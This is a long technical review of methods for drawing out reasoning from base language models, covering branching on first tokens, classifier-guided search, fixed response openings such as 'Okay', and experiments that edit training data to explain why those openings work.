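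*Entropy-Tree* (2026) describes a method that branches wherever the model's entropy is high. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raising the entropy threshold moved the branches later and lowered accuracy. A higher threshold would normally also leave fewer places to branch, so this doesn't isolate the effect of position. Branching equally often but at random positions was significantly worse than branching at high-entropy ones.

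This is consistent with the substitution results. Without a trained model to guide it, a branching method has to try every alternative, and the number of combinations grows with each position it branches on.

### How much of the gain it recovers

Wang and Zhou compared their base models with instruction-tuned versions, which developers make by further training on instructions and answers, including many worked solutions. The tuned PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8% on GSM8K. Branching covered 28.4 of the 33.0 points between the two models, a recovery of about 86%. The results for Mistral-7B cover three tasks, including MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems:

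| Task | Base, greedy | Base, branching | Tuned, greedy | Tuned, branching | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9% | 25.1% | 31.2% | 38.2% | 71% |
| MultiArith | 14.3% | 45.7% | 37.8% | 66.5% | 134% |
| Year parity | 35.0% | 66.0% | 62.2% | 73.5% | 114% |

The recovery column compares ten paths from the base model with one from the tuned model. When both models branch, the tuned model still leads by 13.1 points on GSM8K, 20.8 on MultiArith and 7.5 on year parity. The tuned model also sometimes answered directly, which is why branching helped it.

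The target matters even more. The target models were instruction-tuned models from 2024 or earlier, which learned mainly to write short worked solutions, unlike RL-trained reasoners, which write thousands of tokens and check their own steps. A recovery of 86% therefore means that branching replaced most of what instruction tuning added on school-level problems. It cannot be compared with recovering the gain from RLVR on AIME.

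### Asking for steps in the prompt

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting can also stop a base model from answering directly, and it takes much less compute than branching. It adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the question and generates one response. Wang and Zhou compared the two methods on two models. Wang and Xu (2025) repeated the comparison on three small base models in *ThoughtProbe*, while testing their own method.

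| GSM8K accuracy | Greedy | Step-by-step prompt | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 Large (Wang and Zhou) | 34.8% | 75.1% | 63.2% |
| Mistral-7B (Wang and Zhou) | 9.9% | 17.5% | 25.1% |
| Mistral-7B (Wang and Xu) | 11.9% | 26.2% | 25.8% |
| Gemma-2-2b (Wang and Xu) | 6.4% | 16.9% | 14.3% |
| Phi-1.5 (Wang and Xu) | 5.7% | 7.2% | 23.1% |

On PaLM-2 Large, the prompt scored 12 points higher than branching with about a tenth of the compute. On Mistral-7B, branching scored 7.6 points higher in one comparison and 0.4 points lower in the other. The two groups report similar branching scores, so nearly all of the difference between their comparisons comes from the prompt's score, which suggests that the wording or the way of extracting answers differed. Phi-1.5 is the only model for which branching was clearly better on GSM8K, but on MultiArith it scored 83.9% with the prompt and 25.0% with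 branching. The prompt also scored higher on MultiArith for the other two models.

Recovery is lower when the baseline is a prompted model. The prompted PaLM-2 Large scored 7.3 points above the instruction-tuned version, so there is no gain from instruction tuning for a decoding method to recover. On Mistral-7B, recovery falls from 71% to 55% with Wang and Zhou's prompted score as the baseline, and to slightly below zero with Wang and Xu's scores for both the prompt and branching.

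Besides accuracy, Wang and Zhou's case for branching is that prompts bring in human knowledge of how to solve a task, which makes it hard to tell what the model could do by itself. This is a strong objection to prompts with worked examples, because they found that on the more artificial tasks the model mostly copied the method shown in the examples. The objection is much weaker for "Let's think step by step", which contains no information about how to solve the particular problem. Both that phrase and an unusual first token make the base model write down reasoning that it could already produce. Branching gives cleaner evidence of the model's own ability because nobody has to choose a phrase, but it has no consistent advantage in getting correct answers.

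### Problems that need more steps

To see where branching stops working, Wang and Zhou made synthetic tasks of increasing difficulty and ran them on PaLM-2 Large, with 100 examples at almost every level. In the coin-flip task, the model must say whether a coin still shows heads after several people have flipped it or left it alone. In "web of lies", it must use a chain of statements about who lies to work out whether a person tells the truth. The arithmetic task uses expressions that vary in length and nesting depth.

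| Task | Difficulty, easiest first | Greedy | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 2, 3, 4 rounds | 70, 53, 48% | 94, 57, 55% |
| Web of lies | 3, 4, 5 statements | 76, 58, 53.6% | 87, 63, 57.6% |
| Arithmetic | Four levels | 39, 19, 8, 0% | 56, 42, 35, 16% |

The first two tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%. With three or more coin flips, branching scores about the same as guessing. Wang and Zhou conclude that the model could find a correct chain of thought when the solution needed one or two steps, but became less reliable at three or more.

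The arithmetic results fit that account less well. Accuracy falls as the expressions get harder, but the gains from branching (17, 23, 27 and 16 points) do not decline steadily. Accuracy on the harder expressions improved only when Wang and Zhou tried more first tokens, which suggests that some correct paths start from lower-ranked first tokens.

On coin flips and web of lies, the model often worked step by step but lost track of the current state. On arithmetic, it tended to calculate from left to right instead of following the order of operations. A different first token can get the model to start working through a problem, but it cannot correct a procedure that the model carries out wrongly every time. Wang and Zhou attribute the pattern to pretraining data, which contains far more simple word problems than tasks like these.

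### Guiding the branches with a classifier

ThoughtProbe extends the search beyond the first token and replaces the confidence score with a trained classifier. Wang and Xu generated ten responses per question for a set of GSM8K training questions, and had GPT-4o separate correct step-by-step solutions from direct answers. They recorded the base model's internal activations as it produced these responses, and trained a logistic regression to tell the two apart. With the best choice of layer, the classifier scored over 80% on standard classification metrics.

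The search starts with ten first tokens, as in CoT-decoding, and keeps the three whose activations the classifier scores highest. It branches twice more, adding 20 tokens each time and keeping the highest-scoring continuations, then completes the remaining branches with greedy decoding. Each branch votes for its answer with a weight equal to its last classifier score. Accuracy on GSM8K was 38.2% for Mistral-7B, 20.6% for Gemma-2-2b and 37.4% for Phi-1.5, which is 6 to 14 points higher than with plain branching. It was only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than with tree-of-thought prompting, in which the model proposes several steps and assesses them itself.

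The search often found correct answers that it did not choose. For Mistral-7B, at least one branch reached the correct answer on 85.4% of GSM8K questions, more than twice the final accuracy. Some of those branches will have reached it by luck, since many branches end in small whole numbers. Still, the gap resembles the one between pass@1 and pass@k, and shows that choosing an answer was a bigger problem than generating it. The classifier did little to close the gap at the final stage, where a plain majority vote over the same branches scored 39.2%, slightly better than the weighted vote. It was more useful on the other benchmarks, where weighting added about two points for Mistral-7B.

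In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and Xu labeled the training data with a cruder rule, contrasting correct responses of more than 30 tokens with shorter incorrect ones, and reported 40.2% for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. The model's scores on the other three benchmarks are the same to two decimal places in both versions. A newly trained classifier would be unlikely to reproduce them this closely, so it is unclear which labels produced the published results.

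ThoughtProbe also relies more on resources outside the base model than CoT-decoding does. The base model writes every token, but the classifier that chooses among them was trained on GPT-4o's labels of correct solutions. ThoughtProbe's accuracy therefore does not show what the base model can achieve with decoding alone.

### Cost, and finding the answer

CoT-decoding generates ten responses where greedy decoding generates one. The paths are independent, so they can run in parallel, but the computation still grows roughly in proportion to their number. The number of generated tokens can rise more than tenfold, because the greedy response may be a single number while some of the added paths contain long reasoning. Luo and colleagues found that their own version gained little beyond about five paths.

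The confidence score also needs an answer that a program can locate. Luo and colleagues tried replacing the last-number rule with a general one. They added "So the answer is:" to each path and measured confidence on what the model wrote next. On GSM8K and MultiArith, accuracy often fell nearly to the level of greedy decoding. This would be expected if the score depends on copying, because a model that has to restate its answer can copy a bare guess from the path as easily as a calculated result, and the difference in confidence between them disappears.

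Free-form answers are harder still, because two correct responses may not share a word. On SQuAD, the correct answer appeared in 60.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's greedy responses but in only 40.9% of those chosen by CoT-decoding with the added phrase. Luo and colleagues' version, which reached 67.2% on SQuAD, groups answers by meaning and gives more weight to longer reasoning. It also spreads its ten first tokens further down the ranking, using positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. On GSM8K, it beat CoT-decoding for Llama-3.1-8B, with 41.7%, but scored 3.9 points lower than CoT-decoding for Mistral-7B and 3.6 points lower for Gemma-7B.

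### Base models that already write out their steps

All of these gains come from models released in 2024 or earlier, most of which answered directly by default. Many newer base models already write out a chain of thought under greedy decoding, so branching isn't needed to uncover one. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, less than a quarter the size of Mistral-7B, solved 61.8% of MATH-500 when given only the bare question, and they describe such models as already similar to fine-tuned ones. Zhang and colleagues got 71.8% on the same benchmark from Qwen3-4B-Base with greedy decoding.

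The contrast with sampling has also weakened. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.1% with ordinary sampling, almost the same as with greedy decoding. Its 16 responses to an AIME problem had 15.6 different openings on average, so it doesn't need a special procedure to vary them.

The likely first tokens still depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues listed the most probable first tokens for several recent base models. With a prompt that asks for a boxed answer, Qwen3-14B-Base starts with "To" about a third of the time, and Olmo-3-7B often starts with "The", "We" or "First". These are natural ways to begin a solution. With the prompt used in its RL training, Olmo-3-7B most often starts with a full stop and a new line, or with "and", as if it were finishing the sentence in the prompt. Branching might help more with that prompt.

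The main experiments in these recent papers do not include CoT-decoding, so its recovery on Qwen3 or Olmo-3 remains an open question. The closest evidence comes from Wang and Zhou's tests of branching on top of the step-by-step prompt, which also makes most responses contain reasoning. On PaLM-2 Large, taking the most confident of ten paths raised the prompted score only from 75.1% to 78.6%. A majority vote over ten ordinary samples reached 85.3%, and adding up confidence by answer reached 87.0%. When the model already reasons, then, most of the benefit seems to come from combining several answers, and little from finding the one path with reasoning in it. (Mistral-7B gained much more, from 17.5% to 40.2%, but the low prompted score suggests that the prompt often failed to produce usable reasoning.)

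The compute needed would also be a larger obstacle. Ten paths from Qwen3-4B-Base would take about five times as many tokens as one response from its RL-trained version, based on the response lengths Zhang and colleagues measured on AIME problems. A single opening that worked on every problem would remove the need to generate and score multiple paths.

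## Fixing the first words of the response

Wang and colleagues searched for openings of this kind for several base models and found effective ones for most. Olmo-3-7B solved 78% of MATH-500 problems when every response began with two fixed tokens, compared with 42% without them. A version trained with RL solved 75%.

### What a fixed opening isolates

Accuracy splits into an opening and a continuation just as the probability of a response does. If p(c | x) is again the probability of opening c, and a(x, c) is the share of continuations that are correct after it, the model's accuracy on problem x is

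accuracy(x) = Σ p(c | x) × a(x, c),

summed over all possible openings. Training can make good openings more probable, or it can improve what the model writes after them. Prefilling gives one opening a probability of 1 and leaves every a(x, c) unchanged, so any gain comes from continuations that the base model could already write.

The responses Olmo-3-7B wrote freely on MATH-500 show how much the opening can matter. Most began with a full stop because the prompt's last sentence lacked one.

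| Start of the response | Share of responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop and a blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop and a single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

The weighted average is 41.5%, the model's ordinary accuracy. These figures alone don't show that the blank line helps, since the model might use it mostly on easy problems. But on the 340 problems where only some responses began with a blank line, those responses were correct 47 percentage points more often than the others. When Wang and colleagues prefilled the full stop and blank line on every problem, accuracy was 76.6%, so easy problems cannot explain the difference.

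### Searching without reference answers

The search for an opening uses 30 problems from the MATH training set:

1. A beam search proposes 20 openings. It keeps the 20 most probable first tokens, averaged over the problems, extends them by one token, and again keeps the 20 most probable results. Openings of one token can stay in the list.
2. The model writes 16 continuations of each opening on each problem.
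3. The procedure discards any opening that leaves responses without an answer more than 10 percentage points more often than free generation does.
4. Among the rest, it picks the opening whose final answers have the lowest entropy, averaged over the problems.

If a fraction p(a) of the 16 responses give answer a, the entropy is −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a). It is 0 bits when all 16 agree, about 0.8 when they split 12 to 4, and 4 when they all differ. For Olmo-3-7B, the winning opening was a full stop and a blank line (together one token) followed by "Okay", with an entropy of 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 for free generation. For Qwen3-14B, it was "Alright" with a comma, with an entropy of 0.41 bits, compared with 0.87 for free generation.

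Agreement among responses can serve as a proxy for accuracy because a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so responses that make unrelated mistakes rarely reach the same number. Agreement is misleading if the model keeps making the same mistake, and it would be weaker evidence for yes-or-no questions, where all wrong answers are the same.

Missing answers are another risk. The procedure counts them all as the same answer, so an opening that stopped the model from answering at all would produce perfect agreement. The third step guards against this, but only if the model normally gives answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, for which none of the tested openings worked, the lowest-entropy candidate was the end-of-text marker.

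To check the opening chosen for Olmo-3-7B, Wang and colleagues tested 500 two-token openings on MATH-500. The chosen one ranked eighth, with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for the best. Entropy predicted accuracy poorly further down the list of 20 candidates. A new line followed by "Problem" had the fifth-lowest entropy but only 6.3% accuracy.

The beam search can also miss good openings that the model would rarely write. "Okay" without the blank line scored 74.9%, although it ranked 542nd on average among possible first tokens. After the blank line, "Okay" is the most probable next token, so the blank line alone works almost as well as the full opening.

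For comparison, the researchers ran GEPA, a prompt optimizer that uses another language model and feedback on which answers are correct. It found explicit instructions to analyse the problem carefully, which scored 67.0% on Olmo-3-7B and 79.3% on Qwen3-14B. The two-token openings scored 77.9% and 86.6% without using reference answers. The researchers ran GEPA only once per model, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a longer search could find.

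### Accuracy on seven benchmarks

For each model, Wang and colleagues used the same opening on every benchmark. They sampled 32 responses per problem, with up to 31,744 tokens each. Besides the benchmarks already introduced, they used 40 problems from the AMC 12 (an easier competition than AIME), 300 problems from OlympiadBench, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks graded by unit tests. Each group of three scores below is for the base model, the base model with the fixed opening, and the RL-trained model, in that order.

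| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B | Recovery | Qwen3-14B | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2, 77.9, 75.0% | 109% | 72.2, 86.6, 86.8% | 99% |
| GSM8K | 45.1, 85.9, 60.5% | 265% | 84.4, 94.7, 94.5% | 102% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9, 59.5, 66.2% | 81% | 46.1, 72.1, 71.4% | 103% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0, 23.3, 35.2% | 49% | 10.1, 30.0, 26.6% | 121% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8, 22.7, 30.0% | 60% | 7.6, 21.3, 21.9% | 96% |
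| OlympiadBench | 24.7, 36.5, 41.6% | 70% | 34.3, 51.4, 50.4% | 106% |
| HumanEval | 50.2, 69.8, 68.5% | 107% | 86.3, 82.6, 88.7% | None |

On Qwen3-14B, the opening recovered essentially all of the gain on all six mathematics benchmarks, but accuracy on HumanEval fell by 3.7 points. With a different prompt and the opening selected for that prompt, HumanEval accuracy rose by 4.2 points, so an opening chosen on mathematics can transfer to code but doesn't always.

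For Olmo-3-7B, recovery was about 100% on MATH-500 and HumanEval but only 49% to 81% on the four harder mathematics sets. Recovery was 265% on GSM8K, mostly because the trained model scored strangely low there, doing worse on these school problems than on MATH-500. The trained model solved 97.2% of the GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts, so it can evidently do the mathematics.

Recovery on MATH-500 was somewhat lower for three other models, at 77% for Olmo-3-32B, 81% for Qwen3-4B and 72% for Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B.

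On MATH-500, the opening barely changed the share of problems that Olmo-3-7B solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), which was 94.0% without it and 95.4% with it. The gain there comes from solving the same problems more reliably. On the 2024 AIME, however, the opening raised Qwen3-14B's pass@16 from 37.9% to 61.5%.

### What RL does to these openings

If good openings account for most of RL's gain, RL should make them more probable. Wang and colleagues trained both models for 300 steps of GRPO on the 7,500 MATH training problems. The probability of the selected opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Consistent with this, the base and trained models diverged most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that, whether the base or the trained model had written the text.

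A small divergence can still matter when it recurs over thousands of tokens, so the researchers also swapped openings between the models. One model wrote everything up to the first blank line and the next two tokens, and the other model continued. The results are for Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500:

| Opening written by | Continuation written by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
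| Base model | RL-trained model | 43.7% |
| RL-trained model | Base model | 77.7% |
| RL-trained model | RL-trained model | 75.1% |

Accuracy changed by more than 30 points depending on which model generated the opening, but by less than three depending on which model generated the continuation. The second row is a hard test for the trained model, though, because some of the base model's openings already give an answer.

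In a similar experiment in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), the base model continued from the first 20 tokens written by a model that had only the largest component of RL's weight changes. Its accuracy came close to that of the model with the full RL update. Twenty tokens are roughly a sentence and can contain a first step towards the solution, so this is weaker evidence than a result obtained with a fixed word, which carries no information about the problem.

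Wang and colleagues also raised the probability of the opening without RL, by editing one weight matrix in the last layer. They wanted the change ΔW that favours the opening most for a given disturbance to ordinary text. If G is the gradient of the opening's log-probability and C is the average of hhᵀ over the layer's inputs h on ordinary text, the best direction is

ΔW ∝ G C⁻¹.

The factor C⁻¹ keeps the edit small along directions that are common in ordinary text. The researchers computed G from ten prompts and scaled the edit until the opening had a probability of 95%. Both models then scored about as well as with the opening prefilled, and their predictions of web text hardly changed.

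In further runs, the researchers prefilled the opening during GRPO and trained only on the continuation. Before the first update, the prefilled models already performed as well as models trained with standard RL for about 100 steps on Olmo-3-7B and 50 on Qwen3-14B. Training the prefilled models improved them little, while standard RL gradually caught up. RL on the MATH problems therefore seems to have had little left to improve once the opening was in place.

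### How strong the trained models are

That conclusion may depend on the training. The RL version of Qwen3-14B in the benchmark table learned only from the MATH problems, with responses of at most 4,096 tokens. The RL version of Olmo-3-7B is a separate model that the Allen Institute trained and released. Wang and colleagues also tested both trained models with the opening prefilled, which makes it possible to compare base and trained continuations after the same two tokens:

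| Benchmark, opening fixed | Olmo-3-7B: base, RL | Qwen3-14B: base, RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.9, 75.3% | 86.6, 87.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 59.5, 69.8% | 72.1, 71.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3, 34.4% | 30.0, 29.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 22.7, 28.8% | 21.3, 23.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.5, 42.2% | 51.4, 52.6% |

For Qwen3-14B, the differences are small, as expected if training changed little besides the opening. The trained Olmo-3-7B leads its base model by 6 to 11 points on every benchmark harder than MATH-500, even though both start with the same words, so its training must have improved the continuations too. The swapping experiment could not show this because it used only MATH-500.

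Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a problem set larger than MATH and found that prefilling "Alright" recovered only 35% of the gain on AIME.

Full post-training adds much more than either RL run. The reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B scores 96.5% on MATH-500, and compared with that score, the fixed opening recovers about 66% of the gain instead of 109%. The difference is larger on AIME. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on these models, a 7B model scored 73.2% on the 2024 problems and 64.2% on the 2025 problems after fine-tuning on long reasoning, preference training and RL. The base model with its fixed opening scored about 23% on both, so the opening recovers only about a fifth of the gain. The evaluation settings differ, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of over 40 points.

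The *Olmo 3* model scored 69.6% and 57.6% after fine-tuning alone, so most of its lead comes from imitating long reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that the high recovery rates apply only to RL run directly on a base model.

### Whether longer responses explain the gain

The opening made Olmo-3-7B write more. Average length rose from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but the average depends heavily on the 12% to 16% of responses that hit the limit. The median, which better describes a typical response, roughly doubled from 740 tokens to 1,488.

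Longer responses alone do not produce the gain. Wang and colleagues tried ten openings of randomly drawn tokens. All ten led to longer responses than free generation, and accuracy ranged from 27% to 47%. The opening with the longest responses, which averaged 11,540 tokens, scored 33%. Several of the 20 openings from the beam search also led to responses about twice as long as those from the selected opening, but scored below free generation.

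The researchers then cut the existing responses off at various lengths and graded only the text before the cut. Responses with the selected opening were more accurate than free generation at every limit from 1,000 tokens up, and reached the trained model's accuracy with about half the tokens. Extra length may still be part of how the opening works, since checking a solution takes tokens. The comparison rules out only the explanation that any additional tokens would have helped as much.

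Fixing the opening takes fewer tokens than generating more responses and taking a majority vote. On Olmo-3-7B, the vote needed nine freely generated responses to match one response with the fixed opening, which took 6.7 times as many tokens. On Qwen3-14B, it needed 18 responses and 8.7 times as many tokens.

### How much could be answer format

A response can also score higher because the grader can find its answer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) graded the same responses twice, first with extraction code from public repositories and then with an extractor that also reads answers stated in ordinary text. With the second extractor, 82% of the gain from RL on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics disappeared for four pairs of 7B models. The base models had often given the right answer outside the box where the first extractor looked.

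The effect was close to zero on MATH-500 and GSM8K for extractors that read the last box. For both base and trained models, 96% to 97% of responses with a readable answer contained a box. Lyu did not test Olmo-3 or Qwen3, so these results make a large format effect less likely for those models but don't rule it out. Lyu also cites an experiment in which rewarding a model only for producing a box gave about half the gain of the true reward on MATH-500. Some of that gain may not come from formatting, because such a reward may also teach the model to finish its solution.

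The style of the responses gives more direct evidence for Olmo-3-7B. Wang and colleagues searched 2,000 responses per opening for checking phrases such as "let me verify":

| Opening word | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Median length in tokens | Responses with a checking phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen freely | 41.5% | 740 | 49% |
| "Okay" | 76.9% | 1,488 | 97% |
| "To" | 56.7% | 368 | 5% |
| "Answer" | 17.2% | 5 | 1% |
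| "Problem" | 6.3% | 722 | 16% |

When the model opens with "Answer", it states a result in the requested format without any working. If it opens with "Problem", it tends to restate the task and may never solve it. In free generation, roughly 30% of responses start with a single line break followed by one of these two words, so some of the gain comes simply from getting the model to attempt a solution.

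Starting the response with "To" is a useful baseline for that part, because it normally leads to a plain worked solution. It gains about 15 of the 35 points that "Okay" gains over free generation. The other 20 points are the gap between a plain solution and one in which the model deliberates and checks itself, and answer format probably doesn't explain that gap.

Worked examples provide another test, since they show the model both how to solve a problem and how to present the answer. With four examples in the prompt, the fixed opening still raised Olmo-3-7B's score from 38.8% to 67.5% and Qwen3-14B's from 52.3% to 83.0%. But it added almost nothing for SmolLM3-3B, and only two or three points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes out solutions by default.

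None of these tests measures the format effect directly. Regrading the responses with a second extractor, as Lyu did, would show how large it is.

### First words in reasoning-trained models

The first word still matters after reasoning training. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer responses with more checking, and were more accurate on mathematics, when they started with "Okay" or "Alright" rather than "To" or "Let". On arithmetic in unusual number bases, an opening such as "Okay" raised accuracy by up to 60%. On simple questions about capital cities, "To" worked better, because the models otherwise tended to reason too much.

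A first word might have this effect only by changing the next few sentences, which then shape the rest. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three R1-distilled models in *Beyond the Opening*. They took the first 200 tokens of an existing response, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue. In the MATH-500 results below, the original response began with "To" or "First", which they replaced with "Okay".

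| Model | Remaining tokens, original and replaced | Accuracy, original and replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 266, 2,260 | 62.8, 70.9% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 240, 1,104 | 71.3, 79.9% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 278, 1,992 | 53.4, 66.8% |

The remaining reasoning became 4.6 to 8.5 times as long, although the 199 tokens in between were identical. The reverse replacement shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy by at most about two points. The effect was much weaker on programming tasks, where replacing a long-reasoning word with a short-reasoning one cut the remaining length by only 5% to 13%.

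To find out how one token can have such a lasting influence, Liu, Yan and colleagues compared the model's predictions after "First" and after "Okay", with all later text held fixed. The 10% of positions with the largest JS divergence contained 69% to 82% of the total. At these positions, the model also tended to give more attention to the first token. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.)

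The researchers then blocked attention to the first token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. This reduced the difference in length between the two openings by 51% to 96%. Blocking it at every third position changed more positions but had less effect. The result shows that the model keeps using its first token directly long after writing it, although some reduction was expected because the researchers had selected positions where that token made a difference.

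A second test kept "First" at the start but sampled from the model's predictions for a response starting with "Okay" at the sensitive positions. This made the reasoning 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. As in cross-sampling between a base and a trained model, a low enough threshold for sensitivity would reproduce the "Okay" condition by construction, so the informative result is how few positions were needed to lengthen the reasoning.

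All three models learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the same mechanism may not operate in base models. Liu, Yan and colleagues suggest that models learn during training to associate such words with long reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested this idea in base models by editing the training text.

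## Changing the training data to find out why openings work

"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data. A trace is a long chain of thought, usually written by another model. The word is common because reasoning models from DeepSeek and Alibaba usually start with "Okay" or "Alright", and developers train new models on those models' outputs, as *Mid-Think* (2026) points out.

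Counting words cannot show that these traces are why "Okay" works as an opening, because the model could also have learned it from ordinary text, where people write "okay" before thinking something through. The counts are also a poor guide to which openings work, since "Hmm" opens only 13 of 148,607 traces but works about as well as "Okay". To find the cause, Wang and colleagues changed the traces and trained the model again.

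### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

They started from the last checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B's pretraining, before any mid-training, and trained it on three versions of the same 10 billion tokens:

- **Original:** the mid-training text as released.
- **Renamed:** the same text with "chicken" in place of every "okay".
- **Redirected:** the renamed text, with one more change. In a set of short question-and-answer documents, "Okay," replaces the label "Question:" at the start of a paragraph.

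The three runs used the same recipe, document order and random seed, so the edits are the only planned difference between the models. The researchers then tested each model on MATH-500, prefilling each response with a full stop, a blank line and one word.

| Opening word | Original | Renamed | Redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen freely | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
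| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Alright" | 30.9% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

Renaming made "Chicken" about as good an opening as "Okay". When the original model had to factor an algebraic expression after "Chicken", it made up a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the renamed data continued with "so I need to factor the expression" and factored it correctly. In most ordinary sentences it still treated a chicken as a bird or as food, so it had learned a second use for the word at the start of a paragraph.

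Accuracy also rose by about 10 points when the model chose its own opening, much less than the 35 points gained with "Chicken". The edited models started a solution more often, which may explain the rise, but Wang and colleagues did not establish the cause. The evidence from HumanEval is weaker because "Chicken" scored only about two points more than free generation after the renaming.

All the scores are low because the runs covered only a tenth of the normal mid-training. When the researchers renamed the word in the full 100 billion tokens, the model scored 76.9% with "Chicken" and 75.1% with "Okay". At the same stage, the model trained on unedited data scored 18.2% with "Chicken" and 75.4% with "Okay".

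### Why "Okay" still works after its removal

The renamed model had no "okay" in its mid-training data, yet it reasoned well when the researchers supplied the word. Removing the word mainly made the model less likely to write "Okay" itself, with the probability after the blank line falling from 15% to about one in two million. The text after "Okay" hardly changed, and still tended to begin with a comma and "let's see".

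Part of the explanation is that the model had learned something about "Okay" before mid-training. The opening already improved accuracy at the end of pretraining, and its advantage grew during mid-training. The results for "Hmm" suggest that the model may also treat such words as near-synonyms, so what it learns to write after one carries over to the others. "Chicken" isn't similar to any of the usual openings, so the model needed training examples with that opening.

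The redirected text gave "Okay" a competing use, and accuracy after "Okay" fell to 0.2%. The model now wrote and answered a new question after "Okay", ignoring the problem in the prompt. It could still solve such problems, since it scored 40.1% after "Chicken".

Wang and colleagues got the same pattern with "alright". Accuracy after "Duck" rose from 4.6% to 35.3% when they renamed "alright" to "duck", and accuracy after "Alright" fell to 6.5% when they then redirected it. They trained only once on each version of the data, but differences this large, repeated with other words, are unlikely to be noise.

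### An instruction with no meaning

The same method works on instructions in the prompt. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the 10 billion tokens and retrained the model. They then put either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt and let the model write the whole response.

Trained on the original data, the model scored 12.2% on MATH-500 with the ordinary instruction and 6.4% with the nonsense one. Trained on the edited data, it scored 14.9% and 16.5%. The nonsense phrase went from 5.8 points behind to 1.6 points ahead, although it describes no way of solving a problem.

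This weakens Wang and Zhou's objection that prompts bring in human knowledge. At least some of the effect of "step by step" comes from the kind of text that followed the phrase in training, and a meaningless phrase can acquire the same effect. But the ordinary instruction still worked after its removal from the training data, so its meaning or its earlier uses may also contribute.

### How few examples are enough

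The researchers also tested SmolLM3-3B, for which reasoning traces make up only 0.55% of the tokens in the last stage of training, compared with about 8% of Olmo's mid-training data. This time they changed "Okay" only at the start of traces and of paragraphs within them, at 1,495 places in 2 billion tokens.

That was enough to raise accuracy after "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%, while accuracy after "Okay" stayed at about 19%. When the experiment was repeated with traces making up 10% of the data, accuracy after "Chicken" rose from 1.4% to 25.8%, matching "Okay". A few examples can therefore create an association, and more examples strengthen it.

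The association also depends on what comes just before "Okay". In SmolLM3's traces, "Okay" follows a tag that marks the start of the thinking. The redirected model (with 10% traces) scored 2.4% when "Okay" followed a blank line, but 25.0% when it followed the tag. The redirection changed only what the model did with "Okay" at the start of an ordinary paragraph.

### Which training documents a response resembles

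Wang and colleagues also looked for these associations inside the model, using its hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes at a given token. The researchers collected 48,496 of them from 12,738 training documents in eight groups, such as reasoning traces, mathematical explanations, and short questions with answers. They then took the hidden state at every eighth token of a response and found the ten most similar states in the collection. Their measure was cosine similarity, which for two states u and v is

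cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The result is the share of nearest neighbours that comes from each group of documents. When Olmo-3-7B chose its own opening, 66% of the nearest neighbours came from reasoning traces.

"Okay" raised the share of neighbours that came from reasoning traces, "To" raised the share from mathematical explanations, and "Answer" raised the share from short questions with answers. The renaming also raised the share from reasoning traces after "Chicken", from 36% in the model trained on the original text to 79% in the renamed model, about the same as after "Okay".

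The opening "Problem" is an exception that shows a limit of the measure. It moved the hidden states towards a group called meta-reasoning, which consists of synthetic documents about planning, checking and correcting solutions, but accuracy was only 6.3%. In a typical response, the model gave a "fine-grained rationale" and listed the steps but never carried them out, so a response can resemble text about reasoning without solving anything.

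The neighbours are weaker evidence of cause than the edits, because text that reads like a reasoning trace will probably have similar hidden states to one, whatever made the model write it. The method is also rough, since using a document's neighbours to identify its group gives the right answer only 67% of the time.

The researchers also tested timing by inserting "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in a response. This raised accuracy from 38% to about 70% in the first or second paragraph, but lowered it to between 23% and 30% in the third to sixth. Every insertion initially moved the model's hidden states towards those of reasoning traces, but the change lasted through the next 128 tokens only when "Okay" was in the first or second paragraph. By the third paragraph, the text already written seems to determine how the model continues.

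### What "unmodified base model" means

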